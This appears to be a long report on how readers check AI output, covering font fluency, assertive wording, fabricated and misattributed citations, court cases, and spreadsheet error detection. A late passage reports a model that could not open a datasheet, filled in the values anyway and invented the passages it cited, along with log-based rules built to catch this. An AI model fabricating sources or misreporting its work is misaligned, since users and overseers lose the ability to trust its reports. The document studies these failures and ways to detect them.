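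People may read more carefully when text is harder to read. Song and Schwarz asked 32 students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (it was Noah), printing the question either in black Arial or in a pale grey script font. 88% of those who read it in Arial answered "two", compared with 53% of those who read it in the script font. A second experiment asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua in the Bible (it was Jonah), and the share who answered with a fish or a whale was 47% with the easy-to-read font and 23% with the harder one.

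The hard font also made students worse at answering a question that contained no error. They were asked to name the country famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, 88% answered Switzerland when the question was in Arial, but only 53% did when it was in the script font. The others named another country or said they didn't know. Hard type seems to have made students doubt whatever answer came to mind, right or wrong. Most statements in most documents are right, so a reader who doubted all statements equally would mostly doubt true ones. The groups were tiny, though, and each student in the first experiment counted for about six percentage points.

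The best-known evidence that hard-to-read type helps people avoid mistakes comes from arithmetic puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In *The study that just won't die*, Collins recounts an experiment by Alter and colleagues in which 65% of the people who read such puzzles in a hard-to-read font got all of them right, compared with 10% of those who read them in an easy-to-read font.

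That experiment had 40 participants. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled its data with data from 16 attempts to repeat it, and the benefit vanished. The more than 7,000 people in the pooled data solved an average of 1.43 out of 3 puzzles with easy-to-read type and 1.42 with hard-to-read type (The Learning Scientists, 2016). The researchers who did the pooled analysis, including Shane Frederick, who created the test, also found no benefit in the particular groups and settings they checked, though hard-to-read type did slow people down slightly.

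Later work has not confirmed the idea that hard-to-read type improves reasoning. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit for people with either good or poor number skills. Korn, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample*, studied the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a gain or as a loss. They found no reliable effect of hard-to-read type at first, but in a larger sample it reduced this tendency.

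These failures don't directly refute Song and Schwarz, because solving a puzzle is a different task from noticing a wrong name. But they leave little reason to expect that printing AI drafts in a hard-to-read font would make a firm's staff more careful.

### Assertive wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether people notice fewer errors in text that sounds confident. They instructed five models to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers then marked errors in the outputs without seeing the instructions. The researchers checked 300 of the outputs more carefully themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes outputs in which the model refused the request.

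| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstated the request, crowd workers | Misstated the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers marked the most factual errors in the assertive outputs, where the crowd workers marked the fewest. The crowd workers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious outputs, but at only about a tenth of that rate in assertive ones. These ratios aren't quite detection rates, because some of the crowd workers' marks may have been mistaken.

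The two right-hand columns cover outputs that changed or misrepresented information in the request, such as a summary that altered the news article. The gap was still larger when the wording was assertive, even though the crowd workers only had to compare two texts in front of them to find these errors.

Crowd workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so the task tested more than first impressions. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of outputs, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error.

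The reported rates are rough. Three hundred outputs over five styles is about 60 per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is perhaps eight outputs. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could probably recognize an assertive answer. The instruction affected content as well as tone, as cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong.

The other two styles were simple and complex language. Crowd workers marked factual errors at nearly the same rate in both (5.1% and 4.4%), and the researchers found somewhat more in the simple outputs (25.0% against 18.6%). Long words and technical terms therefore didn't hide factual errors the way assertiveness seems to have.

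Crowd workers also had trouble judging accuracy separately from other qualities. They rated an output as less factual when it answered a different request, even though its facts were no less true. Assertiveness may affect their judgment in a similar way, by improving their general impression of the output. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 across the outputs, which matters for training that rewards convincing answers.

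### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. In the part that varied the wording, 179 people each judged 40 answers. Each answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. A typical long explanation from GPT-3.5, one of the three models, had 115 words, and a typical short one had 34.

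People believed answers that sounded sure more than answers that didn't, which is reasonable if they assume the wording indicates how likely an answer is to be right. But they also believed answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and answers with short ones more than answers with none, even though the researchers had chosen the length without regard to whether the answer was right. The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the scale Ahuja used, from 0.5 (no information) to 1 (perfect separation), people averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

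With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so there was useful information about likely errors that readers couldn't get from the text. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the opening words happened to match the internal probability, with "I am not sure" on the doubtful answers. In those cases, people's estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Such wording gives readers back something like the cue the manager lost when the AI took over her staff's drafts.

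The model's expressions of uncertainty didn't improve the answers that people chose for themselves on the multiple-choice questions. Most of them knew too little about the subject to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. For the trivia questions, the instructions forbade looking anything up. In an office, a well-placed "I am not sure" would presumably help by prompting the reader to open a source.

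### Readers who fill in the gaps

Readers can also make up for the flaws in a fluent text. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, December 2025), three evaluators judged four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts, in three rounds over several months. When an answer was well structured, the evaluators tended to fill its gaps, reconcile its contradictions and treat its guesses as reasonable elaboration.

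One prompt asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, drawing on UNESCO's other work. None of the three evaluators reported a problem. A reader can make sense of the answer by assuming the list is the closest available match to what she asked for, but the answer never establishes that connection.

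Another prompt was a request to plan a cherry blossom trip to Japan for a traveller who could only go in mid-May. Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, suggested three blossom festivals held at other times and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by mid-May. Evaluators rarely reported such misplaced material, and often treated extra detail as a merit. They also tended to give credit for the number of references, whether or not the references supported the answer.

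The furniture chain's analyst could easily do the same with the recommendation in her AI report. To accept it, she has to assume that the customers who chose free delivery would otherwise have spent no more than anyone else. If the paragraph reads well, she may assume this without noticing.

The evidence is thin. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and they never saw clumsier versions of the same answers, so the study can describe what they overlooked but can't show that fluency was the cause. Tiredness could also be the cause, since both the evaluators and the two colleagues who analysed their judgements reported an overwhelming mental load.

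### Checking time and the case for clear writing

Confident wording can change what a reader believes without raising the cost of checking. If it persuades her to stop early, she spends less time checking, and the firm carries more risk from the errors she missed. The cost of checking rises only if she needs more time to find the same errors, and an experiment can show this only if it records time as well as answers.

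Most of these experiments measured only what people believed or noticed. Steyvers and colleagues collected estimates of correctness, Song and Schwarz collected answers, and Hosking and colleagues counted marked errors. Oliveira and colleagues write of a "verification burden" but did not time anyone. Reder and Kusbit recorded times and found that people took longer when they had to watch for wrong terms than when they could answer what the question evidently meant. That extra time was spent on checking, but only of single sentences, and the the experiment didn't compare fluent sentences with clumsy ones. The pooled font data compare easy-to-read text with hard-to-read text, and people took slightly longer on the hard version without getting more answers right.

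Wen and colleagues' programming experiment comes closest, because it recorded both the time evaluators spent and the errors they missed. They spent about as long on each program after the model's training as before, but accepted more of the incorrect ones. If error-finding follows the cost model's exponential curve, the rate at which they found errors fell by roughly 40%. Fluency is unlikely to explain the drop, because the model's programs were harder to follow after training.

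That result also suggests that clear writing helps people who are really checking. Afshan and others found this effect with readable test strings. The function that discounts individual items on the furniture chain's website is also quite readable, so a programmer who knows the shop's rule can see the fault in a few seconds. If the variable names were meaningless and the loop were spread over three functions, she would first have to work out what the code calculated. Readability doesn't help a programmer who doesn't know the rule, and the tidy names may reassure her, as Willison feared.

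Clear prose also helps a reader who stops to question a claim. When a model writes "Customers who chose free delivery spent 20% more", an analyst can immediately ask who those customers were. If it had written that "delivery-related engagement showed a 20% uplift across the relevant cohort", she would first have had to work out what the sentence was comparing.

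## Fabricated and misattributed citations

A citation tells the reader where to check a claim, so a false one ought to be easier to expose than a false sentence with no source. How easy it is depends on what is wrong with it. A checker can ask whether the work exists, whether the author, title, year and identifier belong to the same work, whether the work supports the claim, and whether it still stands. (An identifier is a code, such as a DOI, that leads to the work's page.)

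| Question | Who or what can answer it | Assumed time | Errors that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Anyone with a database, or a program | 1 minute | Wrong co-authors, unsupported claims, overruled cases |
| Do the details belong together? | The same, comparing every field with the record | 1 or 2 minutes | Unsupported claims, overruled cases |
| Does it support the claim? | Someone who reads it and knows the subject | 15 minutes, or far more for a long work | Claims that were true of the source when it appeared but no longer hold |
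| Does it still stand? | The publisher's page or, for court cases, a citator (a database of how later courts treated each case) | A few minutes | A valid case cited for a rule that comes from an overruled one |

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of legal research tools, lists the steps in checking whether a source supports a claim. The user has to open each source, read and understand it, assess its authority and compare it with the claim. Magesh and colleagues didn't time these steps, so the 15 minutes is only a plausible figure.

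Suppose the furniture chain's analyst gets a new report with ten citations. Looking up whether all ten works exist takes her 10 minutes, and reading them to check that they support the report's claims takes 15 minutes each. If one is invented and two are real but misattributed, the lookups find the invented one in 10 minutes. Reading the other nine takes 135 minutes and finds the two misattributed ones, or about 68 minutes per error. If she stops after the lookups and deletes the invented citation, she can truthfully say that every source is real, though two of the nine don't support the report's claims.

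If 5% of citations are misattributed, spending 15 minutes reading each source is worthwhile only if a missed misattribution would cause at least five hours of extra work. If 30% are misattributed, the threshold falls to 50 minutes.

### Invented references, with and without search

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

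Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. When it did give references, it invented 21.3% of them.

The newer models' 35.3% is higher than some older results, but the tasks were different. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Those models were writing short literature reviews and could cite any papers they knew, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fill a particular gap. Fifty of the 69 passages had been published with an invented reference, so for some of them there may be no suitable paper.

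Search helps, but it doesn't always prevent invention. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten systems with search, from 2024 and 2025, gave as sources. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't work. For 3% to 13%, the Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages, had no copy from any date, so the page probably never existed. (The archive is incomplete, so a few of these pages may have been real.)

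Rao and colleagues report that "deep research" agents, which carry out many searches and write long reports, invented 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. The difference comes entirely from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than the ordinary models' average.

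At the other extreme is OpenEvidence, a medical tool that retrieves documents before it answers. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations it gave in response to 150 prompts and couldn't confirm that any were invented. Such tools may do better than the worst agents because their software copies references from a record instead of leaving the model to write them out, although Rao and colleagues couldn't see inside the commercial systems to test this.

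### Real works with the wrong details

When the models in Topaz's study identified a real paper and gave a working identifier, they gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8%, but an accurate author list only 51.7%. They usually got the first author right and made up the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often, in roughly 77% of responses. Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those responses, and Sonnet in 28.7%.

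Anyone who checks only one field of a citation will miss some errors. One model gave the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. The title is in the index and the identifier works, so a checker has to compare the two to notice the error. In a 2025 copyright case, a lawyer for Anthropic used Claude to write a citation to a real academic journal, and the citation had a false title and false authors, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026).

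Search makes these details more accurate, but not reliable. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with search access the title and first author of each of 931 papers and asked for full references. Of these references, 50.9% were correct in every field. The share of correct fields was 92.7% for highly cited papers and 65.0% for recent ones, so the models still seemed to rely on memory. Many of the errors were minor. The models left out 10.1% of the fields and invented 1.8%.

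A wrong co-author seldom matters to the argument, since the reader can still find the paper. But it may be a useful warning that nobody opened the paper, because anyone who had would probably have corrected the names. The analyst could use these errors to decide which sources to read first.

### Real works that don't support the claim

Magesh and colleagues call an answer *misgrounded* if it is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it, such as a true statement about same-sex marriage that cites a case on police questioning. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is misgrounded or false. Between March and May 2024, they put about 200 legal questions to three commercial tools that search legal databases before answering. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third.

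These figures don't isolate misgrounded answers, and the products have changed since. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for that reason. The study still shows that a citation can be real without supporting the answer. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true in the sense that the links led to real documents.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system called SourceCheckup to compare 58,000 pairs of medical statements and sources from seven models. Depending on the model, the sources didn't fully support between 50% and 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half the responses weren't fully supported. If unsupported statements occurred at random, a response with five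 statements would have an 83% chance of containing at least one. Unsupported statements therefore probably cluster, so a reader who finds one has reason to read the other sources in the same answer.

Of the two false citations in the analyst's first report, the one to a real article is harder to catch. She searches for the invented article and finds nothing, so she can tell that the citation is false without knowing anything about free delivery. The real article passes every quick check, since its title is on the right subject and its link opens, and each check makes her a little more confident. She has to read as far as the results to learn that customers didn't spend more.

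Finding a claim's words in the cited source may not confirm the claim. Westlaw's tool reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in content they created in the online game Second Life. The court's opinion contains nearly the same words, but they describe what the defendant had announced. A lawyer who searched the opinion for the phrase would find it and might not read further. In other answers, the tool stated the opposite of what a court had decided.

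Whether a source supports a claim is also a matter of judgement, unlike whether the source exists. When a fourth evaluator relabelled 48 answers from the Stanford study as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, the new labels matched the original ones 85.4% of the time. The evaluators had legal expertise and written criteria, so an office worker with a deadline will presumably find some citations hard to classify even after reading the source.

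### Sources that no longer stand

Retracted papers and overruled judgments still exist, so a careful reader can find one and confirm that it supports a claim without learning that nobody should rely on it. The publisher's page for a retracted paper normally carries a notice, but a copy saved elsewhere may not.

Legal sources can be harder to check, because a wrong answer may cite a case that is still good law. Lexis+ AI answered one question with the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes the test and which no court has overturned, so a citator would show no warning for it. In another answer, the tool cited *People v. Lopez* in support of an earlier decision that *Lopez* had overturned. Reading *Lopez* would expose that mistake at once, but checking whether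 *Lopez* is still good law would not.

### Who noticed in court

Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill. The total can only go up, so it doesn't show whether the problem is getting worse. Keckley (2026) reports in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* that the number of court cases with such errors fell in the second and third quarters of the year.

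The true number is certainly higher. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that many invented citations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they spot, and that most decisions come from state trial courts and never reach the big databases.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief on 1 March 2023 opposing an airline's motion and cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers questioned the cases in their reply two weeks later. When the court asked for the decisions, the two lawyers submitted copies, but these couldn't verify the citations because ChatGPT had written them too. In June, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the citations instead of correcting them.

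The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which partial checking failed. A law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven more quotations that were missing from the decisions or misrepresented them, and fined the lawyer $1,000. The clerk's discovery should have prompted the lawyer to check the whole brief.

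Blaze News reports that some of the false material in the Sullivan & Cromwell motion consisted of invented passages attributed to real cases. A search for the case names would not have caught these passages. The firm admitted to about three dozen errors.

Blaze News counted about 1,500 instances of invented case law in Charlotin's database, 750 of misrepresented case law and 500 of false quotations, but only 30 or so of outdated advice and 15 of repealed law. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives similar proportions from an analysis by a company called LawDistrict, though that analysis may well have used the same cases. Invented cases outnumber misrepresented ones by two to one, whereas tests of tools with search find unsupported claims more often than invented sources. This is probably both because most of these litigants used ordinary chatbots,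 which may invent more cases, and because judges and opposing lawyers catch invented cases more easily. The court figures are therefore a poor guide to which errors are common.

### Accepted papers with invented references

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched all 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They confirmed at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference, 3.7% of papers had a confirmed invented reference. The papers' authors and reviewers had all had the chance to notice these references. Sakai and colleagues published their count in January 2026, less than three months after EMNLP 2025 but more than 18 months after the first conference they covered.

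They attribute the reviewers' failure to the small number of false entries. About two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two suspect references, in lists with a median length of 39. A reviewer might question a paper she has never heard of in her own specialty, but outside it she has no such clue. An earlier audit by Topaz's team found the same difficulty in medicine. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the invented references were specific to the topic, correctly formatted and credited to real researchers.

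The usual figure for NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, is 100 invented references in 53 accepted papers, each of which had gone to three to five reviewers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) takes this figure from GPTZero, a company that sells detection software and benefits from publicity about the cases. GPTZero's own staff confirmed them. The 53 papers are about 1% of those scanned, a lower rate than Sakai's for EMNLP, but the methods differ too much to compare the conferences.

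The largest audit estimates the total number of invented references without judging each one. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers with bibliographic databases. A small, steady share had always failed to match, mostly because of formatting or gaps in the databases, so they counted only the increase after language models appeared. By August 2025, this excess was 1.91% of references in SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and social science, and between 0.21% and 0.39% in the other three collections they studied. If the trend continued to December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

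These rates are far below Topaz's because people still choose most references themselves and catch some of the false ones. Moderators and peer reviewers catch few of the rest. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to the preprint site arXiv got past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. In a set of biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review.

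### What automatic lookup leaves to check

Checking whether a source exists can now be largely automated. Rao and colleagues wrote a program that tests a web address and searches the Wayback Machine for old copies, and let three models use it while they answered questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also classes 0.4% to 1.8% of the final links as probably invented, which doesn't quite fit these figures, but few bad links remained by either measure. A smaller model used the program but kept proposing addresses the program had flagged.

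Looking up references also makes their details more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch had models revise their references against publishers' records, which raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct.

A failed lookup doesn't prove that a work is invented. Sakai's program flagged 2,950 papers, but only 295 contained an invented reference. The chance that a paper contained one was about 5% if it had one flagged reference and 77% if it had four or more. A conference that rejected papers over a single flag would therefore mostly reject papers with no invented references. The program still saved time. At a minute each, looking up all 741,656 references by hand would take more than 12,000 hours, compared with 68 for the 4,104 it flagged.

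Finding a paper in a search is also becoming less reliable evidence that it exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that correspond to no real publication and appear only because other papers cite them. Invented package names pose a similar problem, since they look genuine once somebody registers them. Zhao's own method accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented reference that enough people had copied would have counted as real. Opening the work itself, or at least its publisher's page, is a safer check.

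Lookup can also make an error harder to find. Suppose a model cites an article on free delivery, and a program finds that the article doesn't exist. The model can replace it with a real article on the subject without changing the claim. If the new article doesn't support the claim, an error that took one minute to find now takes 15. Rao and colleagues measured whether the final links worked, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens.

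Fully automatic lookup would save the analyst with ten citations at most 10 of the 160 minutes. Software that compares claims with sources could save much more. SourceCheckup shows that this is possible for medical statements, and doctors' assessments support its results. Magesh and colleagues thought automated grading was unsuitable for their legal questions and did all the grading by hand.

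## Wrong numbers in tables, extractions and analyses

A wrong number usually doesn't look wrong by itself, as a misspelt word often does. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on human error and spreadsheets, reports that proofreaders catch about 85% to 95% of slips that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of slips that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live". Almost every slip in a number produces another real number, so a reader can notice it only through *redundancy*, which is any other information she has that limits what the number could be, such as a total, a unit, a known range or a second source.

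Suppose the furniture chain made 412 late deliveries last quarter in the north, 389 in the midlands and 455 in the south, or 1,256 in all. An AI system copies these figures into a report and writes 398 instead of 389. If it also copies the total, the rows add up to 1,265 above a printed total of 1,256, and anyone who adds the column knows that something is wrong. The difference of 9 suggests what happened, because swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of 9. It even suggests where. The rows come to 9 too much, and 398 is the only one of the three figures that such a swap would lower by 9. (This is a hint and not proof, since one difference in nine is a multiple of 9 by chance.)

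If the AI instead adds up the rows it copied, it prints 1,265, a total that matches those rows even if they contain a copying error. The table in the analyst's first report had this problem, with £48,100 for £41,800 and a matching total of £114,000. The ledger's own total would have been £107,700. She could have detected the error by comparing the two totals, without checking each cell. The difference of £6,300 is again a multiple of 9. Asking an AI to copy the source's total as well as calculate one can therefore make a table easier to check.

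Reconciling a balance with a list of transactions, one of the tasks in Ahuja's study, relies on the same kind of redundancy. Checking against an independent total still won't reveal two errors that cancel out, or a swap that puts 412 and 389 in each other's rows.

A known range is a weaker check because it exposes only large errors. The Journal of Accountancy recommends charting spreadsheet data, and gives the example of a payroll in which 400 hours entered instead of 40 stands out at once. An entry of 46 hours instead of 40 would be hard to spot this way. People may not be good at noticing even large errors without such help. Raymond Panko, a University of Hawaii professor who has studied spreadsheet errors for decades, writes in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) that looking over spreadsheets for reasonableness is a common way to test them, but that he knows of no evidence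 that it substantially reduces errors or catches the most serious ones.

### Errors that survive a recalculation

Suppose a colleague uses the source data to repeat the calculation that the AI's report describes. The chain made 15,700 deliveries in the quarter, and 8.0% of them were late. It took 25,120 orders, including those that customers collected from a shop.

| Kind of error | Example | Does repeating the calculation reveal it? | What else could reveal it |
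|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 398 late deliveries for 389 | Yes | A total copied from the source |
| Unit or period | One month's figure in a quarterly table | Only if she reads the source's headings | Figures for other quarters |
| Formula | A sum that leaves out the south and gives 801 | Yes | Adding the column by hand |
| Denominator or filter | 1,256 divided by all 25,120 orders, which gives 5.0% | No | The carriers' own figures for late deliveries |
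| Method | A forecast of 5,024 late deliveries next year, from four times a Christmas quarter | No | Last year's figures for each quarter |

Repeating a calculation tests whether the AI carried out the steps correctly, but not whether it chose the right steps. The colleague gets 5.0% every time she divides 1,256 by 25,120, and both numbers match the company's records. To notice the error, she has to realise that customers collected 9,420 of the orders themselves, so those orders could not be delivered late. The forecast is harder to question because she also has to know how the business varies over the year.

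In both cases she needs a second way to get the answer, and there may not be one. Panko observes that spreadsheets rarely crash when they are wrong, and that most of their calculations go well beyond anything people used to do by hand, so testers usually have nothing to compare the results with. The only independent check may be a second spreadsheet, and if its builder also counts the collected orders, both will show 5.0%.

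### How often people find errors in spreadsheets

Researchers have measured how many errors people find when they inspect spreadsheets cell by cell. Most of this work is decades old, and all of it concerns spreadsheets that people built, so an AI's tables may contain a different mix of errors.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students searched a spreadsheet for eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% on average. They then met in groups of three, and the groups reported 83%. The groups only pooled the errors their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found. If each member had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, three people would together have found about 95%, so the members tended to miss the same errors.

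These students had to work for the full 45 minutes. Panko (2006) reports in *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* that another group could stop whenever they felt they had done all they could. They stopped after 32 minutes on average and found 52% of the errors. The exponential curve in the cost model fits both results fairly well, since a finding rate of 0.022 per minute predicts 63% after 45 minutes and 51% after 32. The second group may therefore have been just as good at finding errors but stopped too soon. However, two averages can't confirm the curve, and some kinds of error are much harder to find than others.

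Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts the average at 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 people. The spread around that average is wide. In a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, 65 people with nearly seven years of spreadsheet experience on average looked for 15 planted errors, and Anderson also ran 11 error-checking tools on the same spreadsheet. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, reprint the results, of which these are a selection:

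| Planted error | People who found it | Score of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Sum includes extra cells | 57% | 9% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Mistyped number in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Sum of values that shouldn't be added | 17% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Average of all 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

The mistyped number is the error most like writing 398 for 389. Two-thirds of the people missed it and none of the tools flagged it, presumably because nothing else in the spreadsheet conflicted with it. A sum with the wrong range is easier to notice because the reader can compare the formula with the labels and cells around it. A number stored as text looks like any other number on the screen, but software can test for it directly.

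More than half the participants noticed when a formula left out a variable, yet Panko warns that people detect very few omissions. Both can be true if the variable appeared elsewhere on the sheet, where a reader could see that the formula didn't use it. But if someone building a budget forgets one of ten costs altogether, nothing on the sheet shows that it is missing.

It is less clear how much experience helps. Panko describes a 1993 experiment by Galletta and others in which experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than novices but found no more errors. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports a later experiment by Bishop and McDaid in which developers from industry found more formula errors and broken rules than students did. Participants found few clerical errors, perhaps because nobody had told them to look for any. Teo and Lee-Partridge (2001),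 in *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection*, found that detection depended on practice at finding errors and on the error's type and prominence.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors reflect an experimenter's idea of what errors look like, which may make some checks seem more effective than they are. Aurigemma and Panko avoided this problem by using spreadsheets with mistakes that business students had made themselves while projecting a company's income. The 44 spreadsheets contained 97 errors. Other students, who each inspected one spreadsheet, found 56% of the errors, which is close to the usual rate for planted ones. Two error-checking tools did far worse. Five students who knew where every error was ran both tools and judged whether the tools had usefully flagged each error. They counted 5 useful flags out of 970 opportunities,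 or about 0.5%.

The main reason is probably that 84% of the errors were planning errors, in which the student had the wrong calculation in mind before typing. The formula then correctly implements the wrong plan, so a tool that looks for odd formulas has nothing to flag. Inspectors found 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the execution errors, in which a student planned the right entry but typed the wrong one. The wrong denominator and the Christmas forecast would both count as planning errors.

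Aurigemma and Panko tested only the tools' automatic flags and left out features such as maps of a spreadsheet's structure. They also discuss an inspection of 50 working business spreadsheets in which tools, including such maps, turned up about 80% of the errors found. But the inspectors spent just over three hours on each spreadsheet and didn't talk to the people who built it, so they may have missed many planning errors. If so, the tools' share of all the errors would be lower than 80%.

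### A correct value from an unopened datasheet

AI systems can also produce a correct number by a faulty process. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) describe a service at the chip maker Infineon that extracts values from datasheets, the documents in which manufacturers specify what a component can do. While choosing models for the service, they compared each extracted value with the datasheet. One model, Alibaba's Qwen, passed this check on every item without opening the datasheet. A setting meant to keep answers in a fixed format had blocked the text that begins a tool call, so the model could not open the file. It filled in the form anyway and invented the passages it cited as its source.

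This was a natural fault, and a person found it by reading the log of tool calls. The values may have come from the model's training or from its prompts, which Ye and Lin later found had been leaking the answers in two places. They fixed both leaks and repeated their main tests. In either case, comparing values could not have exposed the fault, because the values were right. For a component that neither its training nor its prompts covered, the model could have filled in the same form with a wrong value. A user could have caught the fault by searching the datasheet for one of the model's quotations.

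Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that use only the log. One flags a run that never opened any part of the datasheet. The other flags a run that opened it but never used the full-text search or the table extractor, which an agent would need for a second look. They tested the rules on 25 values from the datasheets of three components. Neither rule flagged any of 207 ordinary runs in which three models gave the correct value. Because those runs cover only 25 values, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11% per value.

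Ye and Lin also planted 50 faults by withholding one set of tools or the other and inserting the correct value. The rules flagged all 50, but this was bound to happen because they check whether those same tools were used.

The rules can't detect an agent that uses its tools on the wrong document. In 100 further runs, the tools either returned nothing or opened the datasheet of a different component. The models gave an answer in only 8 of these runs, and all 8 answers were wrong. Six were accurate readings of the wrong datasheet. Claude, for example, copied a row about a motor driver when asked for the operating temperature of a light sensor. A reviewer who compared that value with the page the agent had open would have found a match. Searching the intended datasheet for the agent's quotation worked better, and exposed all 11 runs in which the agent had recorded a quotation.

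### Finished parts with wrong insides

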